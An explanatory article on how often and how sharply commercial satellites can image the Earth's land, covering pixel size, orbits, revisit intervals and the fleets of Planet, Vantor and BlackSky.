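# How closely commercial satellites can watch the whole Earth

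## What resolution, revisit and coverage mean

Commercial Earth observation satellites are privately owned spacecraft that photograph the ground from a few hundred kilometres up. Their owners sell the pictures to governments, companies and researchers. One American firm, Planet, photographs most of the world's land about once a day, with pixels roughly 3 metres wide. Other firms, including Maxar, point sharper cameras at places that customers choose, and can photograph the same place many times a day with pixels of 30 to 50 centimetres. If someone started building a road, an airfield or a missile base, the only commercial pictures of it in the first few days might be the coarser daily ones, unless a customer had asked for sharper pictures of that place.

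### Pixels

The ground sample distance (GSD) of an image is the width of ground that one pixel covers. Crisp, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *The Benefits of Very Low Earth Orbit for Earth Observation Missions*, give it as

GSD = x · R / f

where x is the width of one detector element in the camera, R the distance to the target and f the focal length of the telescope. Halving the distance halves the pixel. The telescope sets a limit of its own, because light spreads as it passes through an opening: the finest detail that it can separate is about 1.22 · λ · R / D, with λ the wavelength of the light and D the diameter of the opening. For green light and a distance of 500 km, details 3 metres apart need an opening of about 11 centimetres, which fits in a very small satellite. Details 30 centimetres apart need about 1.1 metres.

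An object usually has to span several pixels before anyone can recognise it. A car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide covers less ground than one 3-metre pixel, but about 90 pixels of 30 centimetres. In *Design Drivers for a Viable Commercial Remote Sensing Space Architecture*, Scott, Anderson and Rogers show a military scene in which, they argue, an analyst can tell the type of equipment only with 30-centimetre pixels. They worked for Maxar, which sells such images, but they also concede that small pixels alone do not make a picture sharp, because too little light or a slight shake of the spacecraft will blur it.

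Reducing the pixel size from 3 metres to 0.3 metres multiplies the number of pixels by 100, because each old pixel becomes a ten-by-ten square of new ones. One picture of all the Earth's land, 149 million km², holds about 17 trillion pixels at 3 metres and 1.7 quadrillion at 0.3 metres. Satellites have to record and transmit all of these pixels, and a person or a program then has to examine them.

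### Orbits

Commercial imaging companies use low orbits to get sharp images, so their satellites constantly move relative to the ground. A satellite in geostationary orbit, 35,800 km above the equator, keeps pace with the Earth's rotation and has the same third or so of the globe in view all the time. At that distance, however, a telescope needs a mirror 8 metres across to separate details 3 metres apart, and one 80 metres across for details 30 centimetres apart. The National Academies' *Leveraging Commercial Space for Earth and Ocean Remote Sensing* (2022) describes the resulting choice between sharp but intermittent views from low orbits and frequent but coarse ones from geostationary orbits.

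Most Earth observation satellites use a sun-synchronous orbit, which runs close to the poles and crosses each latitude at about the same local time every day. Shadows therefore fall in much the same way from one day's picture to the next, which makes changes on the ground easier to see. The extra pull of the Earth's bulge at the equator turns the plane of the orbit by about one degree a day, matching the Earth's movement round the Sun. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2020) puts the usual altitude at 600 to 800 km. Half of every orbit lies over the night side (University of Twente, *Discuss different types of satellite orbits*), so an ordinary camera gets one daylight pass and one dark pass over a region.

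The fixed hour is also a weakness. Many operators choose about 10:30 in the morning, which, according to Scott and colleagues, gives the best chance of a cloudless view worldwide and enough light in the northern winter. But even a hundred satellites that all pass overhead at 10:30 would miss a convoy that leaves its garage at noon and returns by nightfall.

A satellite in a mid-inclination orbit stays between the middle latitudes north and south of the equator, so it spends no time over the poles. Scott and colleagues estimate that 95% of people live between 50° north and 50° south. But the time of day at which the satellite passes over a given region keeps shifting, and for several days in a row every pass falls at night. Its operator needs at least a second satellite that passes over in daylight on those days.

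### How often a satellite can return

The revisit interval is the time between two successive views of the same place. A "view" can mean an opportunity (the place came within the camera's reach), an image the satellite took, or an image without cloud. In *Towards seamless global 30-meter terrestrial monitoring*, Zhou, Neigh and colleagues (2025) counted the last two for four public satellites, two from the American Landsat programme and two from the European Sentinel-2 programme. On average, the four together observed a given place every 1.6 days in 2022, but only 69 observations that year were cloud-free, or one every 5.3 days.

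Opportunities are a matter of geometry, which Crisp, Livadiotti and Roberts (2018), in *A Semi-Analytical Method for Calculating Revisit Time for Satellite Constellations*, work out step by step. They start with how far to the side a satellite can look. Let h be its altitude, R the Earth's radius, and ψ the largest angle by which the camera can tilt away from straight down. Their equations then reduce to

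θ = arcsin[(1 + h/R) · sin ψ] − ψ

where θ is the reach to one side as an angle at the Earth's centre; multiplied by R (with θ in radians) it becomes a distance on the ground. From 500 km up, a tilt of 30° reaches about 290 km to either side of the satellite's track, 45° reaches 520 km, and 53° reaches 730 km. Altitude helps as well: from 700 km, the 45° tilt reaches about 745 km.

A satellite at 500 km circles the Earth in about 95 minutes. The Earth turns almost 24° in that time, so each orbit crosses the equator about 2,630 km west of the previous one. With a reach of 730 km to either side, the satellite can view a belt 1,460 km wide, which leaves about 1,170 km of equator out of range until a later orbit passes near it. The tracks get closer together towards the poles. At 60° latitude they are about 1,320 km apart, which is less than the width of the belt, so the belts overlap and leave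 no gaps.

Crisp and colleagues computed the longest gap between opportunities for almost exactly this case, a single sun-synchronous satellite at 500 km that must stand at least 30° above the horizon as viewed from the target (a tilt of about 53°):

| Latitude | Longest gap (hours) |
|---|---|
| 0° | 72.6 |
| 5° | 84.4 |
| 10° | 60.7 |
| 20° | 36.9 |
| 30° | 23.7 |
| 40° | 35.8 |
| 50° | 25.2 |
| 60° | 14.4 |
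| 80° | 14.2 |

The method used to calculate these gaps includes night passes because it does not yet account for lighting. A camera that needs daylight would have longer gaps, and much longer ones near the poles for part of the year. *Global Revisit Interval Analysis of Landsat-8 -9 and Sentinel-2A -2B Data* (Li and Chen, 2020) found that in 2018 Landsat-8 made about 25 daytime observations of an average land point on the equator and 296 at 81° north, but none above 66.7° north in December.

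The table is uneven because the number of orbits in a day determines whether each day's tracks fill the gaps left the day before, and a small change in altitude can leave those gaps unfilled. At 550 km, a satellite makes almost exactly 15 orbits a day, so each day's tracks fall nearly on top of the previous day's. The same paper gives a longest gap at the equator of 109 hours for a satellite at that height, even though its calculation allows a steeper tilt than the table does.

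Otherwise, tilting further or flying higher shortens the gaps between views. For a satellite orbiting at 400 km between 60° north and 60° south, Crisp and colleagues give a longest gap at the equator of 59.4 hours if the satellite must be at least 40° above the horizon. Doubling the altitude cuts that to 23.5 hours. Staying at 400 km but lowering the minimum angle to 10° cuts it to 13.1 hours, though a photograph from that angle would show the ground almost edge-on.

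Steep tilts reduce sharpness because the target is further away and each pixel stretches along ground seen at a slant. A camera with 30-centimetre pixels straight down, flying at 500 km and tilted by 53°, produces pixels of roughly 0.55 by 1.1 metres. *Resolution of optical and elevation collections*, documentation from the satellite image seller UP42, gives a milder real example of a picture sold as 50-centimetre whose pixels measure 76.7 centimetres. A revisit figure therefore means little without the pixel size. Scott and colleagues report that on a representative day six of Maxar's planned WorldView Legion satellites could image a point at 36° north 6 times with pixels of 50 centimetres or less, 10 times with pixels of up to 1 metre, and 14 times with pixels of up to 1.3 metres.

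The remaining way to shorten the revisit interval is to add satellites. ESA's *SENTINEL-2 MISSION GUIDE* gives an interval at the equator of ten days for one satellite and five for two. With two satellites, the interval falls to two to three days at middle latitudes. Even a large fleet needs orbits suited to its target latitudes. *On the LEO Satellite Constellation Design for North Atlantic Coverage* (2026) models 64 satellites at 1,000 km and reports gaps of 15 minutes or more in some cases, when the orbits run too close to the poles for those latitudes.

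Adding satellites shortens the average revisit interval more than the longest one. Li and Roy (2017), in *A Global Analysis of Sentinel-2A, Sentinel-2B and Landsat-8 Data Revisit Intervals*, modelled a year of daytime passes, ignoring cloud. With the two Sentinel-2 satellites, the average interval at the median place was 3.7 days and the longest was about 7.0 days. Adding Landsat-8 lowered the average to 2.9 days but left the longest at about 7.0. Many of the extra passes came soon after another satellite's, and the shortest interval at the median place was 14 minutes.

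A second image taken 14 minutes after the first adds very little for anyone trying to catch new activity. If images come in such pairs, one pair a week, the average revisit interval is about three and a half days, and so is the average wait from the start of an activity to the next image. Evenly spaced images with the same average interval would halve that wait.

### Why frequent revisits are not full coverage

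A revisit figure applies to only one place. Coverage is the total area a satellite actually images in a given time, as opposed to the area it could have imaged. It depends on the swath, which is the width of the strip of ground the camera records in one pass. The satellite at 500 km with a 45° tilt can reach any point in a belt about 1,040 km wide, but if its swath is 10 km, it can record only about one hundredth of that belt as it goes by. It can turn from one target to another during the pass, but imaging each target means missing others.

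Operators collect images in two ways, by area scan and by tasking. In an area scan, the satellite images everything it passes over, without a request. Planet's *Creating Tasking Orders* defines a tasking order as a request for new imagery of a specific area within a defined time. Planet sells both services, and its *What's the Difference Between Monitoring and Tasking Subscriptions* describes the scan as "near-daily global coverage" with 3.7-metre pixels.

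The scan is the coarse product because a narrow swath takes too long to cover the land. A satellite in low orbit moves over the ground at about 7 km a second, so a 10 km swath covers 70 km² a second. Imaging the 149 million km² of land would take about 25 days without interruptions or overlap between strips. But half of the orbit is dark and about 70% of the Earth is sea, so the satellite is over sunlit land for perhaps a seventh of the time, and the job would take nearly six months. A camera that always pointed straight down would need about 260 days to close the last gap at the equator, because its strips overlap more and more towards the poles.

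A wider swath would shorten this, but a camera has only so many detector elements in a row, so each pixel would have to cover more ground. Each Sentinel-2 satellite records a strip 290 km wide with 10-metre pixels. A WorldView Legion satellite records a strip 9 km wide with 0.29-metre pixels, according to *WorldView Legion*, an entry in eoPortal's catalogue of satellite missions. Both strips are about 30,000 pixels across.

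Even a scanner does not record everything it could. Li and Roy note that Landsat-8 takes about 725 of a possible 810 land scenes a day. Scott and colleagues report that less than 10% of the land accounts for nearly all of the demand by revenue, so operators of sharper satellites have a commercial reason not to image most of it.

### From an activity to a finding

Suppose that a crew begins to clear ground for a new base in a remote desert. Once the clearing is large enough to show up at the pixel size in use, several things still have to happen before anyone outside knows about it:

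1. **A pass.** A satellite comes within reach of the site in usable light. If it works by tasking, somebody must also have asked for that site.
2. **A clear view.** No cloud, smoke or thick haze hides the ground at that moment.
3. **Downlink.** The satellite sends the image down when it has contact with a ground station or a relay satellite, and the operator turns the raw data into a picture placed correctly on the map.
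4. **Analysis.** A person or a program compares the picture with earlier ones and notices the clearing among all the other changes, most of them harvests, floods and shifting sand.
5. **A decision to look closer.** Somebody judges that this change deserves a sharper image and orders one.

The delay between any two of these steps is a latency, and a latency figure is useful only if the reader knows which two steps it covers. Companies that advertise fast delivery normally count from capture to delivery. This leaves out the wait for a clear pass and the wait for someone to examine the image after delivery. The second wait has no upper limit, because an image can sit in an archive for years before anyone opens it.

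A coarse, wide sensor can flag a place for a sharp, narrow one to inspect, a method specialists call "tip and cue". The satellite with the sharp sensor must then pass over the site, get a clear view and send its data to the ground, while work at the site continues.

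## Planet's daily scan of the land surface

PlanetScope, the fleet Planet uses to scan the land, is the obvious candidate for the coarse, wide sensor. Each satellite, called a Dove, measures 10 by 10 by 30 centimetres and, according to ESA's *PlanetScope*, weighs 5.8 kg. A single Dove photographs too narrow a strip to monitor the land by itself, so Planet flies more than a hundred of them, one behind another, and keeps their cameras running over sunlit land.

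### How the scan works

Planet sends its new Doves into sun-synchronous orbits at 525 km, where they photograph the land below whenever the sun is more than 10° above the horizon. Their coverage extends as far as 81.5° north or south, depending on the season. The cameras point almost straight down and, according to Planet, have a field of view of about 4°.

The current type, the SuperDove, has a 47-megapixel detector and a filter with eight stripes, one for each band of colour from deep blue to near-infrared. Each exposure therefore captures a given spot on the ground in only one band. The satellite takes more exposures as it moves forward, and Planet's software stacks consecutive ones until every spot has all eight bands. This produces overlapping scenes, each about 32.5 km wide and 19.6 km long.

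One SuperDove would need about 82 days to photograph every point on the equator. Planet shortens this to roughly a day with the help of the Earth's rotation. Beneath a sun-synchronous orbit, the ground at the equator moves east by 27.8 km a minute. If a second SuperDove follows the first along the same orbit 70 seconds later, its strip falls just to the west of the first one's. A third satellite adds the next strip, and so on round the orbit. After about 95 minutes the first satellite crosses the equator again, just where the last one left off. The number of satellites that this takes is

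N = T · v / w

where T is the time for one orbit, v the speed at which the equator moves beneath the orbit, and w the width of a strip. With strips 32.5 km wide, N comes to about 82. With the 25 km strips of the earlier Doves it comes to about 106.

Both numbers are minimums, because they allow for no overlap between strips and no spare satellites. If one satellite fails, a gap as wide as its strip opens at the equator on every orbit until the other satellites are respaced to close it. There is more slack away from the equator, where the tracks converge and the strips overlap, so that each place at 60° latitude falls within two of them. This overlap means Planet has to photograph more than the Earth's 149 million km² of land to cover it all once. A rough sum over bands of latitude gives about 190 million km² a day for the land outside Antarctica alone.

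### From a third of the land to nearly all of it

Three NASA scientists founded Planet in 2010 (Planet, 2021), and the company launched its first "flock" of Dove satellites in 2014. In the early years it released most of them from the International Space Station, according to *A Technical Review of Planet Smallsat Data* (Frazier and Hemingway, 2021). These satellites orbited at about 375 km and went no further than 52° north or south. They could not scan northern Europe, most of Russia or most of Canada, and images from 2016 and early 2017 have gaps.

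Planet then moved to near-polar orbits, launching 12 Doves on an Indian rocket in June 2016. eoPortal's *Planet* notes that these were already the thirteenth version of the design, less than three years after the first launch. Later that year, Planet told Quartz that its 63 working satellites photographed more than 50 million km² a day, just over a third of the land (*A startup’s constellation of tiny satellites is now photographing a third of*).

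Planet reported that its satellites covered 91% of the land surface during September 2016. If they had photographed a random third of the land each day, almost none of it would have been left uncovered after 30 days. The missing 9% must therefore have been mostly in places that the satellites did not pass over or could not get usable images of.

Planet told Quartz that it envisioned a fleet of 120 satellites, a little more than the 106 needed if each images a strip 25 km wide. It launched 88 Doves in February 2017 and 48 more in July, and says it achieved "near-daily" coverage of all landmasses that year.

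Planet needs a steady supply of new satellites to keep up that coverage, because a Dove is designed to last only two to three years. The launches on ESA's list total 190 satellites between November 2018 and January 2022. Planet used the replacements to improve the cameras. A scene covered about 290 km² with the first type of Dove, about 575 km² with the second type, the Dove-R, and about 640 km² with the SuperDove. The first SuperDoves flew in April 2019, and Planet says it had upgraded the fleet to them by August 2021.

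### What Planet says about its capacity

Planet has given different figures for its fleet at different times, and they do not rise steadily:

| Source | Date | Satellites | Capacity (million km² a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quartz, from Planet | 2016 | 63 | over 50 |
| Planet, research brochure | 2021 | over 180 | 350 |
| Planet, developer documentation | March 2025 | about 130 | 200 |
| Planet, product page | 2026 | "hundreds" | up to 300 |

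Outside sources also give inconsistent figures for the size of Planet's fleet. *On-the-Fly Fusion of Remotely-Sensed Big Data Using an Elastic Computing Paradigm*, from 2021, lists 130 satellites and daily coverage of 340 million km². *Current and Near-Term Earth-Observing Environmental Satellites, Their Missions, Characteristics, Instruments, and Applications* gives both "200+" and "approximately 130", from two Planet web pages consulted on the same day in March 2024. ESA gives a figure of more than 430, which probably includes every Dove launched so far, since *Current and Near-Term* reports that Planet had deployed more than 452 satellites over the years.

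A SuperDove is over sunlit land about a seventh of the time, so by a rough geometric estimate it can photograph at most about 2.8 million km² of land a day. At that rate, photographing 200 million km² a day would take about 71 satellites, 300 million would take 107, and 350 million would take 125. Planet's capacity figures are therefore all physically reasonable, but 300 million km² would not require "hundreds" of satellites.

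The rate of launches also suggests a smaller fleet. Planet (2026) reports that it launched 40 satellites in the year to January 2026, without a breakdown by type. If all of them were Doves and each lasted three years, that rate would maintain a fleet of about 120. This is a rough estimate, because Doves may outlive their design life. The best present estimate is that Planet can image up to 300 million km² a day, with a fleet that is probably closer to 130 working satellites than to several hundred.

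Planet's product page is imprecise. It gives the size of the image archive as "10+ billion" km², an area the fleet could capture in about five weeks at full capacity. It also says the satellites capture the entire landmass every day, but Planet's technical documentation and ESA both say "nearly all", which is the safer wording to rely on.

Planet is planning another fleet, called Owl, for monitoring broad areas and wants to introduce it sooner, according to Aviation Week's *Planet Eyes Faster Owl Constellation Fielding*.

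### Testing the daily claim

The best evidence of how often PlanetScope has actually imaged the land comes from *A global analysis of the temporal availability of PlanetScope high spatial resolution multi-spectral imagery* (Roy, Huang and colleagues, 2021). The study covered all 175.8 million publicly available PlanetScope images taken from 1 December 2019 to 30 November 2020, with between 100 and 133 satellites contributing each month. It calculated how often the images included each of 4.7 million points, spaced 5.6 km apart across the world's land.

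They calculated the average time between successive published images at each point. The median of these averages was 30.3 hours. Li and Chen modelled the orbits of the four Landsat and Sentinel-2 satellites, which have pixels of 10 to 30 metres, and found a median of 2.3 days. PlanetScope returned nearly twice as often, with much smaller pixels.

Nine percent of the points had no images. Most of these points were in the interiors of Greenland and Antarctica, where hardly anyone lives.

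An average gap of 30.3 hours between images falls somewhat short of "every day". The Doves pass at about the same time each morning, so the gaps are mostly close to whole days. If every gap at the median point were either one day or two, about one in four would be two days, and the average wait from a random moment to the next image would be about 17 hours.

The intervals between images are probably less even than this, because two Doves sometimes photograph the same place on the same morning. If one interval in five were only an hour long, the others would have to average almost 38 hours to keep the overall average at 30.3, and the average wait for a new image would rise to about 21 hours. In both cases the average wait at the median place is less than a day, which is short enough to catch most construction early if the ground is visible.

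The result also fits the size of the fleet at the time. With strips 25 km wide, Planet needed about 106 perfectly spaced satellites to cover the equator daily, and it had between 100 and 133 in several orbits. The interval should be shorter today, because 130 SuperDoves would have about 1.6 times the total strip width needed at the equator. This is an inference from geometry, as no comparable global measurement of the present fleet seems to exist.

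Roy and colleagues' total, about 480,000 images a day, can also be used to check the area covered. The images would have covered about 140 million km² a day if all had been the smallest type of scene, and about 310 million if all had been the largest. The fleet produced a mixture of scene sizes, and neighbouring scenes overlap, so the area of distinct ground was smaller than the combined area of the images. Even the upper figure is below the 350 million km² that Planet advertised in 2021. Part of the difference may be due to the 48 satellites Planet added in January 2021. Another part is due to Planet not publishing every image it took.

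### What counts as an image

Planet's software places each picture on the map by matching features in it to reference images of the same area. This fails when cloud hides the ground or the ground has too few features to match, as on an ice sheet. Planet left such pictures out of its public catalogue during the year that Roy and colleagues studied, so Doves may have photographed some of the points in Greenland and Antarctica that have no pictures in the catalogue.

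The 30.3 hours between published images is longer than the interval between passes, because some passes produced no published image. But it is shorter than the interval between clear views, because a picture half covered by cloud could still enter the catalogue if the other half had enough features to match. Someone looking for a new building can use only the clear views. *GlobalBuildingMap*, a map of the world's buildings made from nearly 800,000 PlanetScope images, relied on images with less than 10% cloud and haze, and a few settlements had no such images in either 2018 or 2019.

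On 19 July 2023 Planet began publishing the unmatched images too, labelled "preview". It attributes about 95% of failed matches to cloud. Repeating the study today and counting every published image would therefore give a shorter revisit interval, even if no more of the ground were visible than before.

This effect could be considerable. Planet says that the pictures it cannot match make up less than 20% of the total. If they had made up a full 20% in 2020, including them would have cut the median interval from 30.3 hours to about 24. The 20% figure is an upper limit and includes pictures of open water. Still, the estimate suggests that the Doves may have passed over the median place about once a day, as Planet claimed, and that the shortfall came largely from pictures Planet could not use.

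### What a morning pass misses

Roy and colleagues found that the most common overpass times for the three types of camera then in orbit were 10:03, 10:16 and 10:29 a.m., one for each type. For each type, 90% of the images were taken within a window of 1.5 to 2.25 hours.

The fixed hour matters little for construction. A trench that a crew digs in the afternoon is still there the next morning, so its first picture comes less than a day late. The hour matters more for things that move or that people can cover up. If trucks park in the open for six hours, starting at a random time, a daily pass has a one in four chance of catching them. The chance of catching them at least once grows if they come back at random times on other days. But if they always arrive at two in the afternoon and leave by eight, the morning pass will never catch them.

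The satellites' timetable is public, so people who want to avoid the cameras could stop work and put equipment under cover for two or three hours every morning. This could hide the aircraft using a new runway, though not the runway itself.

The rule about the height of the sun also creates a seasonal gap. On the shortest day of the northern winter, the noon sun is less than 10° above the horizon everywhere north of about 56.6° latitude. At 60° north, roughly the latitude of Oslo, Helsinki and St Petersburg, the noon sun stays below 10° from late November to late January. The gap in the daily scan there is a little longer because the Doves pass before noon, when the sun is lower.

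### How much detail the images hold

ESA gives the ground sample distance of PlanetScope's cameras as 3.7 to 4.2 metres. Planet resamples the pictures to 3-metre pixels, which adds no detail, so the usual description of PlanetScope as a 3-metre system is generous. The cameras also blur fine detail. In *System Characterization Report on Planet's SuperDove*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2022) measured this blur for the US Geological Survey and found that it was 3.59 to 3.70 pixels wide, or about 11 metres on the ground.

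In these images, two small objects a few metres apart blur together. A cleared field, a new road through forest or a large building still stands out, because each covers many pixels or forms a long line. A single vehicle is at or below the limit of what the images can show.

Finding changes means comparing pictures from different days, which usually come from different satellites. Planet states a typical position error of less than 10 metres. Frazier and Hemingway, who reviewed the technical literature on PlanetScope, report independent measurements of between 4.8 and 19 metres. If two pictures are misaligned by 10 metres, a program that compares them pixel by pixel will detect a false change about three pixels wide along every sharp edge.

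Colours and brightness also vary between images. Frazier and Hemingway show two pictures of the same part of Colorado, taken on the same day by different Doves, in which the ground looks noticeably different. The Doves carry no calibration equipment, and each camera responds to light slightly differently. Researchers have developed corrections for both problems. Large changes on the ground are easy enough to tell from these errors, but small changes, which are usually all that the first days of a building project produce, are harder to distinguish.

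One way to remove clouds is to blend many pictures into a single mosaic. *TEMPO* (2025), which estimates the density and height of buildings worldwide, uses Planet's quarterly mosaics. In those for the third quarter of 2023, only 0.43% of pixels were still cloudy. A mosaic shows what a place normally looks like, but because it mixes images from three months, it can hide a recent change completely. Finding new activity therefore requires the individual daily pictures.

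### How soon a customer gets the picture

Ackerman (2024) writes in *What Is Expected Total Time From Capture to Availability for PSScene Imagery*, a page on Planet's support site, that the company "aims to provide imagery within a day of acquisition". Planet publishes no record there of how often it meets this target.

Customers can choose between speed and quality. When pictures are hard to match to the map, Planet issues a rough version, typically four to six hours before the corrected one. It finalises most pictures 12 to 24 hours after their standard release. Planet also removes the effects of the atmosphere to make pictures from different days easier to compare, and this version is usually ready 8 to 12 hours after publication. A more thoroughly cleaned and aligned series is sold with a 48-hour delay. Pictures from newly launched satellites can take much longer, because Planet holds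 them back until it finishes testing the satellite.

At the median place, a customer would wait an average of about 17 to 21 hours for Planet to take the next image it publishes, and up to another day for delivery if the company meets its target. If no cloud covers a new clearing, the customer would therefore have a picture of it, on average, less than two days after it becomes large enough to show up. Most of the machines working on the clearing would be too small to identify in the picture.

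## Sharper satellites that must be pointed at a chosen site

To identify those machines, the customer has to order a sharper picture of the site. Several companies sell pictures with pixels of 30 to 50 centimetres, taken by satellites with larger telescopes than a Dove's. Each satellite records only a narrow strip, so the operators point them at places customers have requested and leave most of the land unphotographed on any given day.

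IKONOS, which opened this market in 1999, had 82-centimetre pixels and could photograph 240,000 km² a day, according to the Polar Geospatial Center's *Vantor Satellite Constellation*, a guide from the University of Minnesota. At that rate, photographing all the Earth's land once would have taken about 20 months. Vantor, one of the two firms into which Maxar split in 2025, says it has the most capacity today. BlackSky, another American company, flies smaller satellites. Planet sells sharper pictures from two further fleets, SkySat and Pelican, alongside its daily scan. Airbus in Europe runs a comparable fleet, Pléiades Neo, as does Chang Guang in China with Jilin-1, so the figures below understate the whole market's capacity.

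The table's details of Vantor's satellites come from the Polar Geospatial Center. The BlackSky entries come from the company's *Gen-3* specification sheet and its later announcements, and the Planet entries come from Planet's product page.

| Satellites | Number in orbit | Ground sample distance | Swath (km) | Area a day (million km²) | Claimed revisit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorldView Legion (Vantor) | 6 (since February 2025) | 34 cm | 10 | about 3.3 (estimate, see below) | up to 15 visits a day, together with the four below (April 2026) |
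| WorldView-3 (Vantor) | 1 (since 2014) | 31 cm | 13.1 | 0.68 | |
| WorldView-2 (Vantor) | 1 (since 2009) | 46 cm | 16.4 | 1.0 | |
| GeoEye-1 (Vantor) | 1 (since 2008) | 41 cm | 15.3 | 0.35 | |
| WorldView-1 (Vantor) | 1 (since 2007) | 50 cm | 17.7 | 1.3 | |
| Gen-3 (BlackSky) | 5 (September 2026) | 35 cm | smallest scene 3.7 by 4.9 | – | daily (March 2026) |
| SkySat (Planet) | about 15 (2026) | sold at 50 cm | – | – | several times a day (2026) |
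| Pelican (Planet) | at least 3 (2026) | sold at 50 cm | – | – | – |

eoPortal's catalogue gives different figures for Legion, with 29-centimetre pixels and a 9 km strip. Pixel size grows in proportion to distance, so the same camera could produce both sets of figures if eoPortal's are for a height of about 440 km and the satellites now fly at 518 km. That would explain why a satellite Vantor describes as "30 cm-class" has 34-centimetre pixels even when it looks straight down.

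### How ten satellites make fifteen visits

Vantor (2026) claims that its satellites can revisit the same location up to 15 times a day. European Space Imaging, which resells Vantor's images, gives the same number in *Vantor WorldView Legion Satellites* (2024), but only for "some locations". The rate depends on location because the six Legions follow different orbits. Two are in sun-synchronous orbits and pass over at about 10:30 a.m. local time. The other four are in mid-inclination orbits that go no further than 45° north or south.

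A satellite in one of these mid-inclination orbits is travelling almost due east when it reaches its northern limit, so it spends a good part of each orbit near that latitude. Although the Earth turns between orbits, a site at 40° north stays within reach for about four orbits in a row, 95 minutes apart, and is then out of reach until the next day. A satellite in a near-polar orbit crosses the same latitude steeply and gets, on average, no more than one chance a day to photograph the site in daylight.

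The following estimates come from orbital geometry. They count a visit whenever a satellite is at least 30° above the horizon in daylight, ignore cloud, and assume that half of the mid-inclination passes fall in daylight.

| Latitude | Visits a day by the six sun-synchronous satellites | Visits a day by the four mid-inclination Legions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3.8 | 3.2 | 7 |
| 20° | 4.1 | 3.7 | 8 |
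| 40° | 5.0 | 8.7 | 14 |
| 50° | 6.1 | 3.6 | 10 |
| 60° | 8.0 | 0 | 8 |

Vantor's figure of 15 is therefore credible for places around 40° north or south, such as Beijing, Ankara or Madrid. The same ten satellites make about half as many visits to places near the equator or in Scandinavia.

Many of the visits produce mediocre pictures. When a Legion is 30° above the horizon, its pixels measure about 0.6 by 1.2 metres. In Scott and colleagues' example for the planned Legions, fewer than half of the 14 daily visits had pixels of 50 centimetres or less.

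The number of visits also changes from week to week. The mid-inclination satellites arrive about 25 minutes earlier each day, so their passes take roughly two months to cycle through all 24 hours. A satellite that passes over a site around midday one month may pass only at night the next. If Vantor has spaced the four orbits evenly, some satellites gain daylight passes as others lose them, and the changes largely cancel out. Otherwise, 15 visits in one week could become eight or nine in another.

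At 60° north, the eight visits bunch together because they all come from sun-synchronous satellites, which usually pass at around 10:30 a.m. and 1 p.m., according to European Space Imaging. A customer who orders a picture at 2 p.m. will probably have to wait until the next morning.

This problem affects one of European Space Imaging's own examples, a project to count deer in Scotland. The company claims that the Legions can photograph the deer in the early morning and evening, when they are active. But the satellites that pass at those hours never go north of 45°, and even the southernmost point of Scotland is at 54.6°. Seen from there, these satellites are at most 20° above the horizon. At that angle, their pixels would measure about 0.8 by 2.3 metres, so a deer would fill about one pixel.

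The company's other example, southern Turkey, lies close to the best latitude for the Legions. After the earthquakes of 6 February 2023, European Space Imaging received an emergency request for pictures of 21 areas and delivered them from 7 to 9 February. It calculates that with the Legions it could have covered all 21 by 12:07 on 7 February, about 19 hours after the request. Although this is a seller's reconstruction rather than a test, it is a useful indication of what the fleet could do for a high-priority customer with a list of places.

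Delivering an image adds little to the wait. Vantor advertises downlink "as fast as 15 minutes after collection", and European Space Imaging, which receives images at its own ground station in Germany, claims the same. Over most oceans and deserts, a satellite may have to travel further before it can contact a station.

### What 3.5 million square kilometres a day can cover

Vantor says that it can collect more than 3.5 million km² a day in 30-centimetre-class images. The Earth has 149 million km² of land, so one complete picture would take

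149 / 3.5 ≈ 43 days

if there were no cloud and the satellites never photographed the same place twice. PlanetScope, at its claimed maximum of 300 million km² a day, collects more than 80 times as much area, though with far less detail.

The 3.5 million km² figure comes from the company, and nobody seems to have checked it against the image archive, as Roy and colleagues did for PlanetScope's. It agrees fairly well with other claims. European Space Imaging, a reseller, puts the capacity of all ten satellites at 6.6 million km² a day. The Polar Geospatial Center attributes 3.3 million of this to the four older ones, which leaves about 3.3 million for the Legions, or 545,000 km² each. Adding WorldView-3, the only older satellite with similarly small pixels, gives just under 4 million. Vantor claims a higher total on its website, comparing it with the area of Australia, which is 7.7 million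 km². The reseller's 6.6 million is the safer figure. If half-metre pixels were good enough, all ten satellites could photograph the land once in about 23 days.

Even 545,000 km² a day is a lot for one satellite. A Legion records a strip 10 km wide and moves over the ground at 7 km a second, so it would need to run its camera for 130 minutes a day, about two-thirds of the time it spends over sunlit land. It could do that only by recording long, unbroken strips. It would cover much less if it had to keep turning between small sites, so customers who order scattered sites get less area from the fleet than these figures suggest.

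Only about 30% of the observations that Zhou and colleagues counted were free of cloud. At that rate, an operator who retook every cloudy picture would need more than four months, rather than the 43 days, to get one clear view of everything. In practice, operators avoid some of the wasted attempts by checking the weather forecast.

A still larger obstacle is that Vantor has no commercial reason to make such a pass, since by Scott and colleagues' figures less than 10% of the land brings in nearly all of the revenue. If, for illustration, 90% of the capacity went to a tenth of the land, Vantor could photograph that tenth about every five days. The remaining capacity, 350,000 km² a day, would take more than a year to cover the rest of the land once. Under any realistic split, a remote desert would go months without being photographed.

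The same capacity looks ample if another sensor has already found the places to photograph. Photographing one suspicious clearing takes a scene perhaps 10 km on a side, or 100 km². A thousand such scenes would use 3% of Vantor's daily 30-centimetre capacity, or rather more if we include the time the satellites spend turning. A tip-and-cue system would therefore probably have enough sharp pictures, unless its coarse sensor raised tens of thousands of alarms a day or other customers wanted the same passes over the suspicious places.

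Four older satellites account for half of the total area that Vantor can photograph each day. WorldView-1, which has the largest capacity of the four, has been in orbit since 2007. Satellites can also fail early. WorldView-4 was launched in November 2016 and was out of service by 2019. It had the same stated capacity as WorldView-3, so its loss halved the area that the company could photograph at 31 centimetres.

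### BlackSky's smaller satellites

BlackSky photographs particular sites and tries to deliver the images quickly. Its current satellites, Gen-3, take images with 35-centimetre pixels, and the smallest scene a customer can order covers 18 km². One PlanetScope scene covers as much ground as 35 scenes of this size, and covering the Earth's land would take about 8 million of these smaller scenes. One of them can fit an airfield or a port, but the customer has to know its location to order the image.

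The specification sheet lists under 10 hours from order to capture and under 90 minutes from capture to delivery. BlackSky notes that these times vary by customer. If both hold, a customer receives a picture within about half a day of ordering it.

Five Gen-3 satellites had reached orbit by the end of September 2026. The fourth launched on 5 March and was in service less than a week later, according to BlackSky (2026). The fifth launched in September and returned its first images within 24 hours, BlackSky's chief executive, Brian O'Toole, told investors (Benzinga, *BlackSky Technology Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026).

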